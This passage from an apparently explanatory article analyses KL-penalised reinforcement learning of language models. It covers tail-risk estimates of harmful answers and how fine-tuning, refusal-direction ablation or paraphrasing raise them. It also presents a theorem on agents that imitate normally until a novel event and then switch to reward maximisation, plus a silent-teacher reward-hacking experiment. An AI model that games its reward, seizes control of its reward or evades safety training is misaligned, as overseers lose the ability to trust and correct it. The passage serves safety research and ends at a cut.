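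Imitating successes can change the policy very little. In Russo's example, the starting policy chooses equally between two actions, which succeed 49.5% and 50.5% of the time. Imitating the successes raises the probability of the second action from 50% to 50.5%, and the overall success rate rises by 0.005 percentage points, 1% of the possible gain. Russo counts it as an advantage that the method fails visibly, by hardly changing the policy. The guarantee assumes that "success" means what the designers want. If the definition is wrong and s is small, the large factor 1/s multiplies the probability of outputs that merely look successful.

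### Budgets averaged over prompts

The bounds so far apply to a single prompt, but a KL budget usually limits the average KL over prompts. The grouping proof still works for this average if we treat each prompt and its output as a pair. The resulting bound limits the rate of bad outputs across the whole prompt distribution, but only weakly constrains the rate on any particular prompt.

Suppose the policy's KL divergence from the reference model can average at most 0.1 nats per prompt, and the reference produces a bad output with probability one in a billion on every prompt. If the policy spreads the divergence evenly, it can produce bad outputs 0.68% of the time on every prompt. It can also match the reference on most prompts and concentrate the divergence on one prompt in 207, where 20.7 nats is enough to produce a bad output every time. This lowers the overall rate to 0.48%, but if the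 affected prompts are requests for help with a weapon, or share a rare phrase, a test on ordinary prompts may not include any of them.

A fixed β is better in this respect because its bound of exp(R/β) holds on every prompt, as does the bound of n·p for best-of-n sampling. A KL budget would give the same protection only if the designers enforced it on each prompt.

The averaging problem also appears within a single output. Trust-region methods limit how far each update can move the policy. Russo writes several of them in a common form, which sums the divergence over states (for a language model, the text so far) and weights each state by how often the old policy visits it. A large change in a state that the old policy rarely reached therefore adds very little to the sum, even if the new policy goes there often.

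For example, suppose the reference starts a certain kind of reply once in 1,000 times and then takes a harmful step once in a million, for a total of one in a billion. A new policy starts that reply half the time and then always takes the harmful step, so it does harm half the time. If each state's divergence is weighted by how often the reference reaches it, the first change contributes 2.76 nats. The second is a divergence of 13.8 nats but adds just 0.014, because the reference reaches that point only once in 1,000 times. The total is under 2.8 nats. The true KL divergence for whole outputs weights each state by how often the new policy reaches it, and comes to 9.7 nats. Using 2.8 in the KL-budget bound would give the false conclusion that q, the new policy's probability of harm, is at most about 16%.

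## How likely is harmful output before any reward is applied?

The bounds on what training can do all depend on p, the probability that the reference model produces an output in a given class of bad outputs. Estimates of p for models with safety training range from about one in 200 billion to 45%. Much of that variation comes from differences in the prompt. In one case, rewording a request raised the estimate by a factor of 300 million.

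### Sampling the same request 10,000 times

Most safety tests sample one answer, or a few, to each of many prompts. So few samples can't distinguish a harmful answer that appears once in 1,000 samples from one that appears once in a billion. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests in the StrongREJECT benchmark from five models with safety training. None of the requests used a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around a model's refusals. A judge model scored every answer from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted scores of 0.75 or more as harmful.

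| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with a harmful answer in 10,000 samples |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Greedy decoding takes the most probable token at every step, so it usually produces a refusal even when p is several percent. Sampling shows that for most of these requests, three of the five models have a small but measurable p.

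The right-hand column depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. If the judge wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63% of requests would appear to have a harmful answer even if none did. Olmo's 17.9% suggests the error rate is lower, at least for Olmo's style of answer.

Finding no harmful answers in a sample doesn't show that the reference model's probability of giving one, p, is small enough to be safe. After 10,000 harmless samples, p could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence). With rewards between 0 and 1 and β = 0.1, the worst-case reward would raise that probability to 87%.

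### Estimating rarer probabilities

An answer with a probability of one in a billion takes about a billion samples to find. Angell and colleagues reduce the number of samples needed with importance sampling, a standard method for estimating the probability of rare events. They sample from a second model, the proposal, which gives harmful answers more often than the target model they want to measure. Each harmful answer is scored as its probability under the target divided by its probability under the proposal, and each harmless answer is scored as zero. The average of these scores is an unbiased estimate of p.

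Suppose the target gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 samples, the proposal gives one half the time, and the relative frequencies of the different harmful answers are the same under both. Each harmful answer from the proposal gets a weight of 0.0001/0.5 = 0.0002. In 500 samples from the proposal, about 250 are harmful, so the estimate is 250 × 0.0002/500 = 0.0001, with a standard error of about 4% of that value. With 500 samples from the target itself, there is a 95% chance of seeing no harmful answers.

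The ideal proposal is the target conditioned on the answer being harmful, but sampling from it directly would require finding the rare answers first. Angell and colleagues approximate it by changing the target's internal activations:

1. They record the activations on 128 harmful and 128 harmless requests. The difference between the two averages gives a "refusal direction", and removing part of it from the activations makes the model refuse less often.
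2. They bring the altered model back toward the target, by mixing the two models' next-token probabilities or by letting the target take over after the first few tokens. This makes the weights less variable.
3. They try different strengths, mixtures and switching points on a tenth of the requests, and keep the combination that best predicts the harmful answers found there, after weighting those answers by their probability under the target.

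Estimates from 1,000 proposal samples mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples. The researchers also tested for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination (inventing facts), using 20 ordinary but leading questions for each. Sycophancy was much rarer than hallucination in both models they tested, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, and importance sampling had a larger advantage for sycophancy.

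Ten thousand ordinary samples can confirm estimates only down to about one in 10,000. Below that, the method depends on the proposal producing every important kind of harmful answer. If the proposal rarely produces one of these kinds, the estimate will usually be too low, and occasionally far too high.

### The effect of wording

Angell and colleagues next had another model, Grok-3, write 25 paraphrases of each request. Grok-3 refused for four requests, which left 309. The paraphrases often changed p by several orders of magnitude, even though they were not designed as attacks. The table gives the estimates for two requests. The last two columns apply the worst-case bound with β = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1.

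| Request | Model | p, original | p, worst paraphrase | Highest q after training, original | Highest q after training, paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Making someone feel inferior because of their gender | Phi-4 | 1 in 200 billion | 0.15% | 1 in 9 million | 97% |
| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7 million | 0.14% | 0.31% | 97% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 0 | 14% | – | over 99.9% |
| Spreading xenophobic attitudes | Phi-4 | 1 in 1.1 million | 19% | 2.0% | over 99.9% |
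| | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 7.7 million | 28% | 0.29% | over 99.9% |
| | Qwen2.5-7B | 1 in 5,000 | 45% | 82% | over 99.9% |

The zero for Qwen2.5-7B only means that the samples contained no harmful answers.

The highest of 25 noisy estimates also tends to be too high, so the researchers checked 100 requests by ordinary sampling, drawing 100 answers to the original wording of each and 100 to its worst paraphrase. The share of requests with at least one harmful answer rose from 11% to 61% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 5% to 31% for Phi-4, and from 17% to 64% for Qwen2.5-7B. Most of the effect of wording therefore seems to be real.

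A safety bound calculated from one wording of a request applies only to that wording. If a user asks the same thing slightly differently, the reference model's probability p of harmful output may be much higher.

### Forecasting the most dangerous prompts

Developers can test thousands of prompts, but a widely used model receives billions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of prompts to try to predict the highest values of p in a much larger one. They call a prompt's value of p its elicitation probability. Let Q(n) be the value of p that one prompt in n exceeds. Across several kinds of behavior, they found that the surprisal, −ln Q(n), falls roughly as a power of n.

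To make a forecast, they plot −ln(−ln p) against ln n for the ten test prompts with the highest p, fit a straight line and extend it. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a p above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a p above one in 10,000. This tenfold increase in n reduces the surprisal, −ln p, by a third, from 13.8 nats to 9.2. If the pattern continues, one prompt in 10,000 has a p above 0.2%, one in 100,000 above 1.7% and one in a million above 6.5%. At a p of 6.5%, a policy that always misbehaves needs a divergence of only 2.7 nats.

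In the main experiments, a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet without safety training wrote 100,000 prompts about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. The researchers used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were wrong by a factor of about 50 on average (1.7 orders of magnitude), but 72% were within a factor of ten. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the test prompts instead of only the ten most dangerous, was wrong by a factor of about 230. It also underestimated the highest p in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the main method.

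In these experiments, p was the probability of one fixed sentence containing the dangerous information. Computing it takes little compute but leaves out every other wording of that information. Jones and colleagues therefore ran a smaller test in which they sampled full answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked for a key word. The average error was a factor of only 1.5. In a third experiment, they varied the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) and measured how often a model chose power-seeking or self-preserving answers to multiple-choice questions. The average error in the highest probability was 0.05.

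The method assumes that future prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, an assumption that may fail if attackers adapt to the model. The experiments also extrapolated by at most a factor of about 1,000, and a forecast for billions of prompts would have to extrapolate much further.

Angell and colleagues make a similar prediction from their own estimates, without fitting a line. If a share F of test prompts have a p below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts has a p above it is 1 − F^n. For example, if one prompt in 1,000 has a p above 10%, the next 1,000 prompts have a 63% chance of including at least one. They used 30% of the paraphrases to predict results on the other 70%, and the predictions were accurate. But a random split puts paraphrases of the same request in both groups, which makes the test easier than predicting results for new requests.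 This method also can't predict a p higher than any in the test set.

### Base models and safety-trained models

All five models in the table of repeated samples had safety training, so the figures don't show how often a base model would answer the same requests harmfully. Jones and colleagues tested both the base and finished versions of two Claude models, but the main errors they report are averaged over all four models.

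There is indirect evidence that safety training accounts for much of the low p. Angell and colleagues made their models more harmful by removing part of the refusal direction, without further training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that fine-tuning can consistently undo existing safeguards within several hundred steps or fewer. Both results suggest that the model can still produce the harmful answers and has mainly learned not to.

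A base model hasn't been trained to refuse, so its p for a harmful request is probably much higher than a safety-trained model's. Suppose p is 10% for the base model and one in a million for the safety-trained version. Always answering harmfully then requires a divergence of 2.3 nats from the base model and 13.8 from the safety-trained one. At β = 0.1, with rewards between 0 and 1, the worst-case reward raises the probability of a harmful answer to above 99.9% for the base model and to 2.2% for the safety-trained one.

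### The penalty also preserves harms

The KL penalty limits decreases in probability as well as increases. The argument behind the ratio bound also gives a lower limit:

π*(y) ≥ π_ref(y) · exp(−R/β)

where R is again the range of the rewards. Summing over a class of bad outputs gives q ≥ p·exp(−R/β). In the best case, the reward gives every bad output the minimum and every other output the maximum, and the odds of a bad output fall by a factor of exp(R/β).

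Suppose the reference answers a certain kind of request harmfully 10% of the time. At R/β = 5, the optimal policy answers harmfully at least about once in 1,300 times. At R/β = 10, the minimum is about once in 198,000. Lowering β therefore helps to remove a known harmful behavior, but it also raises the maximum probability of an exploit that the reference produces once in a million answers, from 0.015% to 2.2%.

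Harmful output is usually more likely under the optimal policy than this minimum, because ordinary outputs seldom get the highest reward and harmful ones seldom get the lowest. If harmful answers score 0.3 and all others score 0.8, the odds of a harmful answer fall by a factor of only e^5, or about 150, at β = 0.1. If the reward model gives harmful answers the same score as the others, the odds don't fall at all.

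Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, measured how the strength of the penalty, β, affects safety training. They had noticed that safety-trained models are more confident when they refuse than when they give harmful answers, so they rewarded confidence, measured as low average entropy in the next-token distributions, on 15,000 unlabeled prompts. They tested the trained models against 20 kinds of jailbreak. The results match those for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which resisted 84.3% of attacks before training.

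| β | Attacks resisted | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 84.3% | 15.7% |
| 0.01 | 93.6% | 6.4% |
| 0.005 | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| 0.001 | 99.1% | 0.9% |
| 0.0001 | 99.7% | 0.3% |

A stronger penalty preserved more of the reference's harmful behavior, consistent with the lower bound. It also preserved useful abilities. At β = 0.0001, scores fell by 5.6 points on BBH, a reasoning benchmark, and by 3.7 points on HumanEval, a coding benchmark. Both scores were highest at β = 0.005.

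However, the lower bound can't explain the size of the effect. Refusals and harmful answers differed by about 0.68 in average reward, so even at β = 0.01 the optimal policy could reduce the odds of a harmful answer by a factor of roughly e^68. Training actually reduced them by a factor of 2.7. This comparison is rough because the reward changes with the model's confidence and the training method rescales it. Still, the trained model was probably far from the optimum, or its training didn't fully carry over to jailbreak prompts.

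### Bad outputs that training never samples

Ordinary reinforcement learning can also leave rare harms in place, because it directly lowers the probability of a bad output only when it samples that output. If p is one in a million and training draws 100,000 samples for a prompt, there is about a 90% chance that none of them is bad. In that case, p can fall only indirectly, as other outputs become more likely or as the model generalizes from similar examples.

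*Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* shows this in a small experiment. The researchers trained DistilGPT2, a small language model, to continue "This man is a" without toxic language. They limited the output to two tokens so they could calculate exactly the total probability of a list of bad words. Two standard methods reduced this probability quickly at first, but then made little progress.

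The paper's own method, RePULSe, trains a second model to produce low-reward outputs that the policy is still fairly likely to write. It then directly lowers their probability under the policy, alongside ordinary reinforcement learning. In the same experiment, the probability of bad words kept falling to a much lower level than with the standard methods, while the average reward was nearly the same.

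The identity from the derivation of π* helps explain why the improvement can lower the objective so little. If the optimal policy produces outputs from a bad class with probability q, removing that class and keeping the other outputs in proportion lowers the objective by −β·ln(1 − q). For q = 1% and β = 0.1, this is about 0.001. The objective is therefore almost the same for a policy that misbehaves once in 100 answers as for one that never does, so a high score for reward minus penalty is weak evidence that rare harms are gone.

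The researchers also tested RePULSe with a KL penalty on two small chat models, SmolLM-135M-Instruct and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For the Llama model, rewards usually ranged from −10 to 10 and β was 2, so R/β was about 10 and the optimal policy would keep at least 1/22,000 of each bad output's reference probability. For SmolLM, R/β was about 70, which made the minimum negligible. RePULSe can push probabilities below either minimum because it adds a term to the objective. It achieved a better trade-off between average score and bad outputs than the standard methods, although it made half as many updates to the policy.

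Training took longer to converge with weaker penalties, and the standard methods did better because they made more updates. The researchers also expect the method to be harder to apply to a model whose p is already low, since the second model would have few bad outputs to learn from.

### Filtering the pretraining data

Developers can also try to lower p by removing dangerous material from the reference model's pretraining data. O'Brien and colleagues used a language model to extract key terms from 24,453 documents on dual-use biology, then searched the pretraining data for documents containing at least two of the terms. Their strong filter removed every match, or 8.42% of documents in the main stage of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final stage. A weaker version passed the matches in the final stage to a trained classifier and removed only 4.96% of that stage's documents. The filtering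 took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

They then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. To avoid testing dangerous knowledge directly, they used multiple-choice questions on related but harmless biology. The models trained on filtered data did poorly on these questions, with no observed loss in unrelated abilities. They also substantially resisted fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over 10,000 training steps. Models with safeguards added after pretraining could withstand less than a tenth as much.

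This is better evidence of a low p than a refusal is, because the knowledge was difficult to restore even by fine-tuning. Reinforcement learning would give the model less information, since it only scores what the model already writes, while the fine-tuning supplied the missing text.

But a model that lacks knowledge can still guess. Suppose a harmful procedure requires ten independent choices with four options each. A model that gets each choice right 90% of the time produces the correct procedure 35% of the time. A model that guesses at random produces it about once in a million attempts. If correct procedures received the maximum reward and all other outputs the minimum, the optimal policy with the random guesser as its reference could produce a correct procedure about 2% of the time at R/β = 10.

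O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in their context, for example by a search tool. Circuit breaking, a method that disrupts a model's internal processing of harmful text, gave some additional protection. None of the defenses they tested withstood an attack that combined fine-tuning with information in the context.

Filtering is also likely to work best for harms that require specialist knowledge. A model can learn from ordinary text to flatter or mislead people, and removing all the text that teaches this would probably remove much of what makes the model useful.

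## Does a reference trained on trusted behaviour rule out what its demonstrators would never do?

Besides filtering out dangerous knowledge, developers can train the reference to imitate people they trust. The KL penalty then rules out anything to which the reference gives probability zero. But Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell argue in *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* (first circulated in 2024) that a careful imitator has to leave some probability on things its demonstrators would never do, because in a new situation it doesn't know enough to exclude them. Reward can then raise that probability.

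### Why KL and not total variation

The researchers don't blame the KL divergence itself. They prefer it to other measures of distance because a policy with a finite KL divergence from a trusted person's policy never does what that person would never do. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies give to any set of outputs. It offers no such protection, because a change of five percentage points counts the same whether the starting probability was 50% or zero.

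Suppose the policy in the earlier four-output example may differ from the reference by at most five percentage points in total variation. The highest average reward comes from taking five points away from the poor answer and giving them to the fourth output, which the reference never writes and the reward model scores at 1,000. Cohen and colleagues prove more generally that under a total variation limit, the optimal policy raises the probability only of actions that maximize expected reward. If it had raised the probability of any other action, it could move a little of that probability to a better action without getting further from the reference. So when the designers fear reward-maximizing behavior, a total variation limit fails to rule it out, even if the reference perfectly copies the trusted person.

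### Close to the imitator, far from the person

An imitator can closely match a trusted person and still do things that person never would. Suppose the person, choosing between two options, never takes the harmful one, and the imitator takes it with probability 1%. The imitator is very good by the usual standard for predictors, because KL(person‖imitator) is −ln 0.99, or about 0.01 nats. A policy identical to the imitator also takes the harmful option 1% of the time. KL(policy‖imitator) is then zero, but KL(policy‖person) is infinite because the person gives that option probability zero.

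Training an imitator on someone's behavior reduces KL(person‖imitator), which barely penalizes giving a small probability to actions the person never takes. The penalty in reinforcement learning limits KL(policy‖imitator). Safety depends on KL(policy‖person), which can be infinite even when the other two are tiny.

More data helps, but slowly. Suppose the imitator starts out treating every rate of harmful choices between 0 and 100% as equally likely. After n harmless choices, Bayes' rule gives the next choice a probability of 1/(n + 2) of being harmful. The surprisal of a harmful choice is 9.2 nats after 10,000 harmless ones and 20.7 nats after a billion. This assumes that every past choice is relevant to the next one, so even a billion past choices may not help in a situation unlike any the person has faced.

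### Behaving normally until something new happens

The main result, Theorem 1, concerns an idealized imitator that uses Solomonoff induction, which takes a weighted average of the predictions of every computer program that predicts the next action from the history so far. Before the imitator has any data, it gives a program of n bits a weight of 2^(−n), so each extra bit halves the weight. Programs that predict the observed actions well then gain weight by Bayes' rule.

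Trusted people take the first actions, and the imitator learns from those actions. An agent then takes over and maximizes some reward, subject to a limit on its total KL divergence from the imitator over the rest of its life. The agent waits for an event E, which can be any yes-or-no condition on the history that has never been met before. In the paper's example, E is that the next action will probably send an email to the White House.

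The proof builds a reward maximizer out of the imitator's own programs:

1. Take any program in the mixture and write a modified copy. The copy makes the same predictions as the original until E happens, and from then on it predicts the actions of a policy that earns nearly the maximum reward.
2. The modification adds at most Δ bits to the program, so the copy starts with at least 2^(−Δ) times the original's weight.
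3. Until E happens, the two programs make identical predictions. No amount of data from before E can change their relative weights.
4. Every program in the mixture has such a copy. When E first happens, the copies together therefore hold at least a 2^(−Δ) share of the total weight.
5. The copies now all predict the same reward-maximizing policy π, so the imitator gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π gives it.

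With the imitator as the reference, the last step means that

π_ref(a) ≥ 2^(−Δ) · π(a), so ln[π(a)/π_ref(a)] ≤ Δ·ln 2

for every sequence of actions a that the policy might take after E. The KL divergence is the average of this log-ratio, so it is at most Δ bits, or Δ·ln 2 nats. If the modification takes 20 bits, the copies hold at least about one part in a million of the weight, and switching to the reward maximizer requires at most 13.9 nats.

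Cohen and colleagues print the bound as Δ divided by log 2. That is correct if the logarithm has base 2, which makes the bound Δ bits. But their experiment uses nats, which implies natural logarithms, and the bound should then be Δ multiplied by ln 2. In the 20-bit example, multiplying gives 13.9 nats and dividing gives 28.9. The printed bound is still true in that case, but it is about twice as large as the one the proof gives.

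The proof bounds the log-ratio for every sequence of actions, as well as its average. A cap on probability ratios would therefore also allow the switch if the cap were 2^Δ or more, even though such caps protected much better than a KL budget against rare outputs.

### How long is the extra program?

Four things contribute to Δ. The first is the length of a program that computes the reward, which is very short if the agent just adds up the rewards it observes. The second is the length of a description of E. The third specifies how much reward the policy should aim for, and also involves the probability of the history so far. The researchers admit that this term is hard to interpret, though adjusting the target can simplify it. The fourth is a constant for the code that searches for a good policy, applies Bayes' rule and checks whether E has happened.

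The paper calls this constant small, but a KL budget of 20 nats is only 28.9 bits, less than four characters of ordinary text. Code for a search procedure would probably need more than that in most programming languages. Theorem 1 therefore doesn't prove that a 20-nat budget fails, but it gives only an upper limit on the divergence a near-optimal policy needs, and the actual divergence could be lower.

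More importantly, the limit doesn't depend on how much data the imitator has seen or how long the agent acts after E. Collecting a thousand times as many demonstrations doesn't change Δ for any event that is still new. Ordinary training also does little to remove the modified programs, because a share of one in a million lowers the probability of the demonstrators' true behavior by about one part in a million, which adds only about a millionth of a nat to the total prediction loss.

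More data uses up simple events, so later new events need longer descriptions. Cohen and colleagues compare the simplest new event in the last month of your life with the simplest one in your second month. But they prove that the description length of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. The proof relies on the fact that reaching a given time step is a new event. Writing 738,201,946 takes 30 binary digits, but the agent can wait for step 10^12, which has a much shorter description. While it waits, it can copy the imitator exactly, which uses none of its KL budget. Cohen and colleagues also point to self-driving cars, whose developers keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

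The argument that the switch would be harmful also assumes that the agent can recognize strategies such as taking control of its own reward, and that only unsafe strategies of this kind earn nearly the maximum. If safe behavior earned nearly the maximum too, the theorem would still allow a reward maximizer within the budget, but that maximizer wouldn't have to be dangerous.

### Imitation without reward

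Two of the same researchers, Cohen and Hutter, argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025) that an imitator is probably safe if nobody trains it further with a reward. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, so an imitator that did would be imitating humans very poorly, and training works against poor imitation.

One of the arguments Cohen and Hutter reject resembles Theorem 1. David Krueger suggested in 2019 that "accomplish X optimally" is often a simpler idea than "accomplish X as a human would", so an imitator might learn the optimal version. Cohen and Hutter reply that a predictor has to explain the whole dataset, and that a model in which people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few special ones would be "curiously cumbersome".

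The two papers are compatible, because Theorem 1 can hold even if the imitator gives the cumbersome model little weight. If reward-maximizing programs hold one part in a million of the weight, someone who only samples from the imitator will almost never see their behavior. But reinforcement learning with a strong enough reward can make even such a rare behavior common.

### A teacher that learned to say nothing

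Solomonoff induction isn't computable, so Cohen and colleagues looked for a similar effect in a real language model. They trained an agent to write a teacher's side of a conversation. Mixtral-8x7B, a base model, wrote the student's replies and also served as the reference. After each reply, a sentiment classifier scored the student's words from 0 to 1, and that score was the agent's reward. An episode ended when the transcript reached 256 tokens.

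At first they used a fixed penalty per token. When the agent found a strategy with a high enough reward, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty strong enough to prevent this kept the agent from learning much. They therefore built a KL budget into the policy. At each token, the network chooses what fraction of the remaining budget to use, and the program mixes the network's proposed distribution with the reference's so that the KL divergence from the reference equals that amount. During the first half of training, they gradually raised the budget from zero to either 10 or 20 nats per episode.

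With 20 nats, the agent learned to say nothing, and the student said nothing back. An empty reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and it is so short that many more replies fit into an episode. For example, if an ordinary exchange took 60 tokens and earned 0.9, four exchanges would earn 3.6. Silent exchanges of 10 tokens would fit about 25 times in the same space and earn 12.5 in total. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit more of them. With 10 nats, the budget was too small for the agent to change the spacing or guarantee empty replies, but it used nearly all of it to move toward silence and partly succeeded.

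The researchers then asked GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model, to compare pairs of transcripts. The table shows how often it chose each side.

| Comparison | Which teacher is better? | Which is more complex or unpredictable? |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against the base model | 11.3% to 88.7% | 4.0% to 96.0% |
| 10 nats against the base model | 15.3% to 84.7% | 29.0% to 71.0% |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7% to 82.3% | 14.3% to 85.7% |

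More optimization made the teacher worse and simpler. The 95% margins of error are between 2 and 5 percentage points, so the direction of every result is clear, at least as measured by this judge.

### The one-off cost of switching

Most of the divergence occurred in the first few replies. Later silent replies added little, because a language model assigns high probability to a silent turn after several others.

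A small Bayesian example reproduces this pattern. The reference assigns a prior probability of 1 in 10,000 to a teacher who leaves every reply empty. Any other teacher leaves each reply empty with probability 1%, independently of earlier replies. The table gives the divergence from this reference for a policy that leaves every reply empty.

| Silent reply | Reference's probability, given the earlier silence | Divergence (nats) |
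|---|---|---|
| First | 1.0% | 4.60 |
| Second | 2.0% | 3.92 |
| Third | 50.5% | 0.68 |
| Fourth | 99.0% | 0.01 |
| All later replies together | nearly 100% each | less than 0.001 |

However long the conversation lasts, the total is 9.2 nats, which is the surprisal of the always-silent teacher. If the reference instead modelled every teacher as leaving 1% of replies empty, the total for 30 silent replies would be 138 nats. Theorem 1 works the same way, with the reward-maximizing programs in place of the silent teacher.

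Cohen and colleagues also use the experiment to distinguish the reference from the people it imitates. A KL budget of 10 nats lets a policy always produce a type of conversation that the reference produces once in 22,000 times. The researchers doubt that even one in 22,000 real training conversations has a teacher who repeatedly says nothing to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." They infer that the agent is probably more than 10 nats from the process that generated the data, even though it is at most 10 nats from the reference.

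This is a guess about the data. It also works best for an agent that almost always goes silent, and the 10-nat agent did not. If a policy had such conversations only half the time, they would have to be rarer than about one in two billion in the data to imply a divergence of more than 10 nats.

### Total divergence and divergence per token

The researchers next retrained the agents on episodes of 512 tokens with the same total budgets, which halved the average divergence per token. Even with this lower average, the share of empty replies stayed about the same with a budget of 10 nats and rose with 20, since more of the conversation came after the switch.

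A budget of 10 nats over 256 tokens and a budget of 20 nats over 512 tokens both average 0.039 nats per token, but only the 20-nat budget is enough to establish a pattern of silence. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think about total divergence rather than the per-token average. For an agent that writes a million tokens, a limit of 0.001 nats per token sounds strict but allows 1,000 nats in total, which the agent could use on one early change of behavior.

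### How far the experiment supports the theorem

Silence is a simple behavior, and the agent could reach it with a small KL budget even though the demonstrators would rarely or never have behaved that way. This fits the theory. But Theorem 1 also relies on near-optimal policies being simple *because* they are optimal, since a short program can search for them. The silent-teacher result doesn't test this, because silence is a short pattern of text that happened to earn a high reward from this classifier. The researchers acknowledge this and add that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the failure the theorem describes.

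The researchers also did only three runs with the 20-nat budget and four with the 10-nat budget, and they discarded one of the four because its agent earned much less reward than the others. The results show what happens when optimization succeeds, but they are weaker evidence of how often it succeeds.

Mixtral isn't explicitly Bayesian either, but the researchers argue that it is still relevant because its training minimizes the same divergence that an ideal Bayesian predictor would. Instruction-tuned references learn partly by imitating example answers, so the distinction between an imitator and its demonstrators also applies to them, though the experiment didn't test one.

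### A pessimistic imitator

Cohen and colleagues propose replacing the reference with a pessimistic imitator that Cohen, Hutter and Neel Nanda designed in 2022. It keeps a set of plausible models and gives each action the lowest probability that any of them gives it, whereas an ordinary Bayesian imitator averages the predictions of all its models. The lowest probabilities usually add up to less than 1, and with the remaining probability the pessimistic imitator asks a human for help.

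Suppose three models of the demonstrator are plausible, with weights of 60%, 30% and 10%.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C | Ask for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with weight 60% | 70% | 30% | 0 | – |
| Model with weight 30% | 50% | 50% | 0 | – |
| Model with weight 10% | 60% | 20% | 20% | – |
| Ordinary Bayesian imitator | 63% | 35% | 2% | – |
| Pessimistic imitator | 50% | 20% | 0 | 30% |

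The ordinary imitator gives action C a probability of 2%, which reward could raise, while the pessimistic imitator gives it zero because at least one plausible model does too.

To choose the set, the method ranks the models by their current weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all the models above it. If α is smaller than δ times the starting weight of the true model of the demonstrator, the true model stays in the set forever with probability at least 1 − δ. The pessimistic imitator then never gives an action a higher probability than the demonstrator would, so

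KL(π‖pessimistic imitator) ≥ KL(π‖demonstrator)

A policy that stays within a KL budget of the pessimistic imitator therefore stays within the same budget of the actual person. The imitator also assigns probability zero to anything the person would never do, so the support result applies again. The researchers describe the change as moving from "don't do anything I wouldn't do" to "don't do anything I mightn't do".

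The guarantee covers only actions that the demonstrators have zero probability of taking. If they do something harmful even very rarely, only the much weaker KL-budget bound limits how often the policy does it. The guarantee also requires a very small α. If describing the demonstrator takes 1,000 bits, the true model starts with a weight of 2^(−1000), and α has to be smaller still. A smaller α keeps more models in the set, which makes disagreement and requests for help more common.

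In an extreme case, the models could disagree so much that every action has probability zero, and the agent could only ask. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda proved that the cubes of the probabilities of asking have a finite sum over all time, so the probability of asking falls toward zero, but it can fall slowly. For example, an agent that asks with probability 1/√t at step t meets this condition, but it makes about 2,000 requests in the first million steps and never stops asking.

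An agent can rely on help without giving up reward. *Asking for Help Enables Safety Guarantees* (2025) proves that an algorithm able to avoid catastrophe in any situation must also have properties that lead to high reward. Some safe policies still earn much less than others, so avoiding catastrophe doesn't guarantee high reward by itself.

### Could developers build one?

Nobody knows how to compute the pessimistic imitator efficiently. Cohen and colleagues suggest that several separately trained models might approximate the set of plausible models. They hesitate to recommend this where mistakes could be catastrophic, unless there is a strong argument that the trained models cover every important possibility.

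Neural networks also never assign a probability of exactly zero, so the lowest probability among several networks is still positive. If most of them give an action a probability of one in a million and the lowest is one in a billion, taking the minimum raises the action's surprisal from 13.8 nats to 20.7. This is useful, but it doesn't restore the support result, which requires a probability of exactly zero.

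*Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) describes a related method for choosing outputs from k models, assuming at least s of them are safe. The method draws a candidate from a randomly chosen model and accepts it with a probability equal to the average of the s smallest probabilities the models give it, divided by the average of all k. If it accepts nothing after a fixed number of rounds, it abstains. Suppose four of five models give a candidate a probability of 1% and the fifth gives it zero. With s = 1, the method never accepts the candidate, as with the pessimistic imitator. With s = 3, the method accepts it 83% of the time.

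### Objections from readers

Forum readers of *RL, but Don’t Do Anything I Wouldn’t Do* disagreed about whether to rely on imitation in new situations. One thought that if you can extrapolate from past rewards to a new situation, you can probably extrapolate normal behavior too. Another replied that rewards generalize further, since a person could reasonably reward an AI for curing malaria even if some of the steps were not ones that person would plausibly take. A pessimistic imitator would block many such steps or ask about them. The researchers accept this limitation and expect their approach to allow performance that is "decently superhuman" but below the best possible.

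A third reader compared the silent teacher to adversarial examples, images with small changes that fool a classifier. The reader suggested penalizing divergence at several scales, so that a summary of the conversation, as well as each token, would have to look normal. However, if the same procedure summarizes both models' outputs, the divergence between the summaries can't exceed the divergence between the full texts. For example, a policy within 10 nats of the reference already has summaries within 10 nats of the reference's summaries. The extra penalty could still help if it had a higher coefficient, or if it compared the summaries with those of real conversations instead of the imitator's.

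### Making new situations look risky

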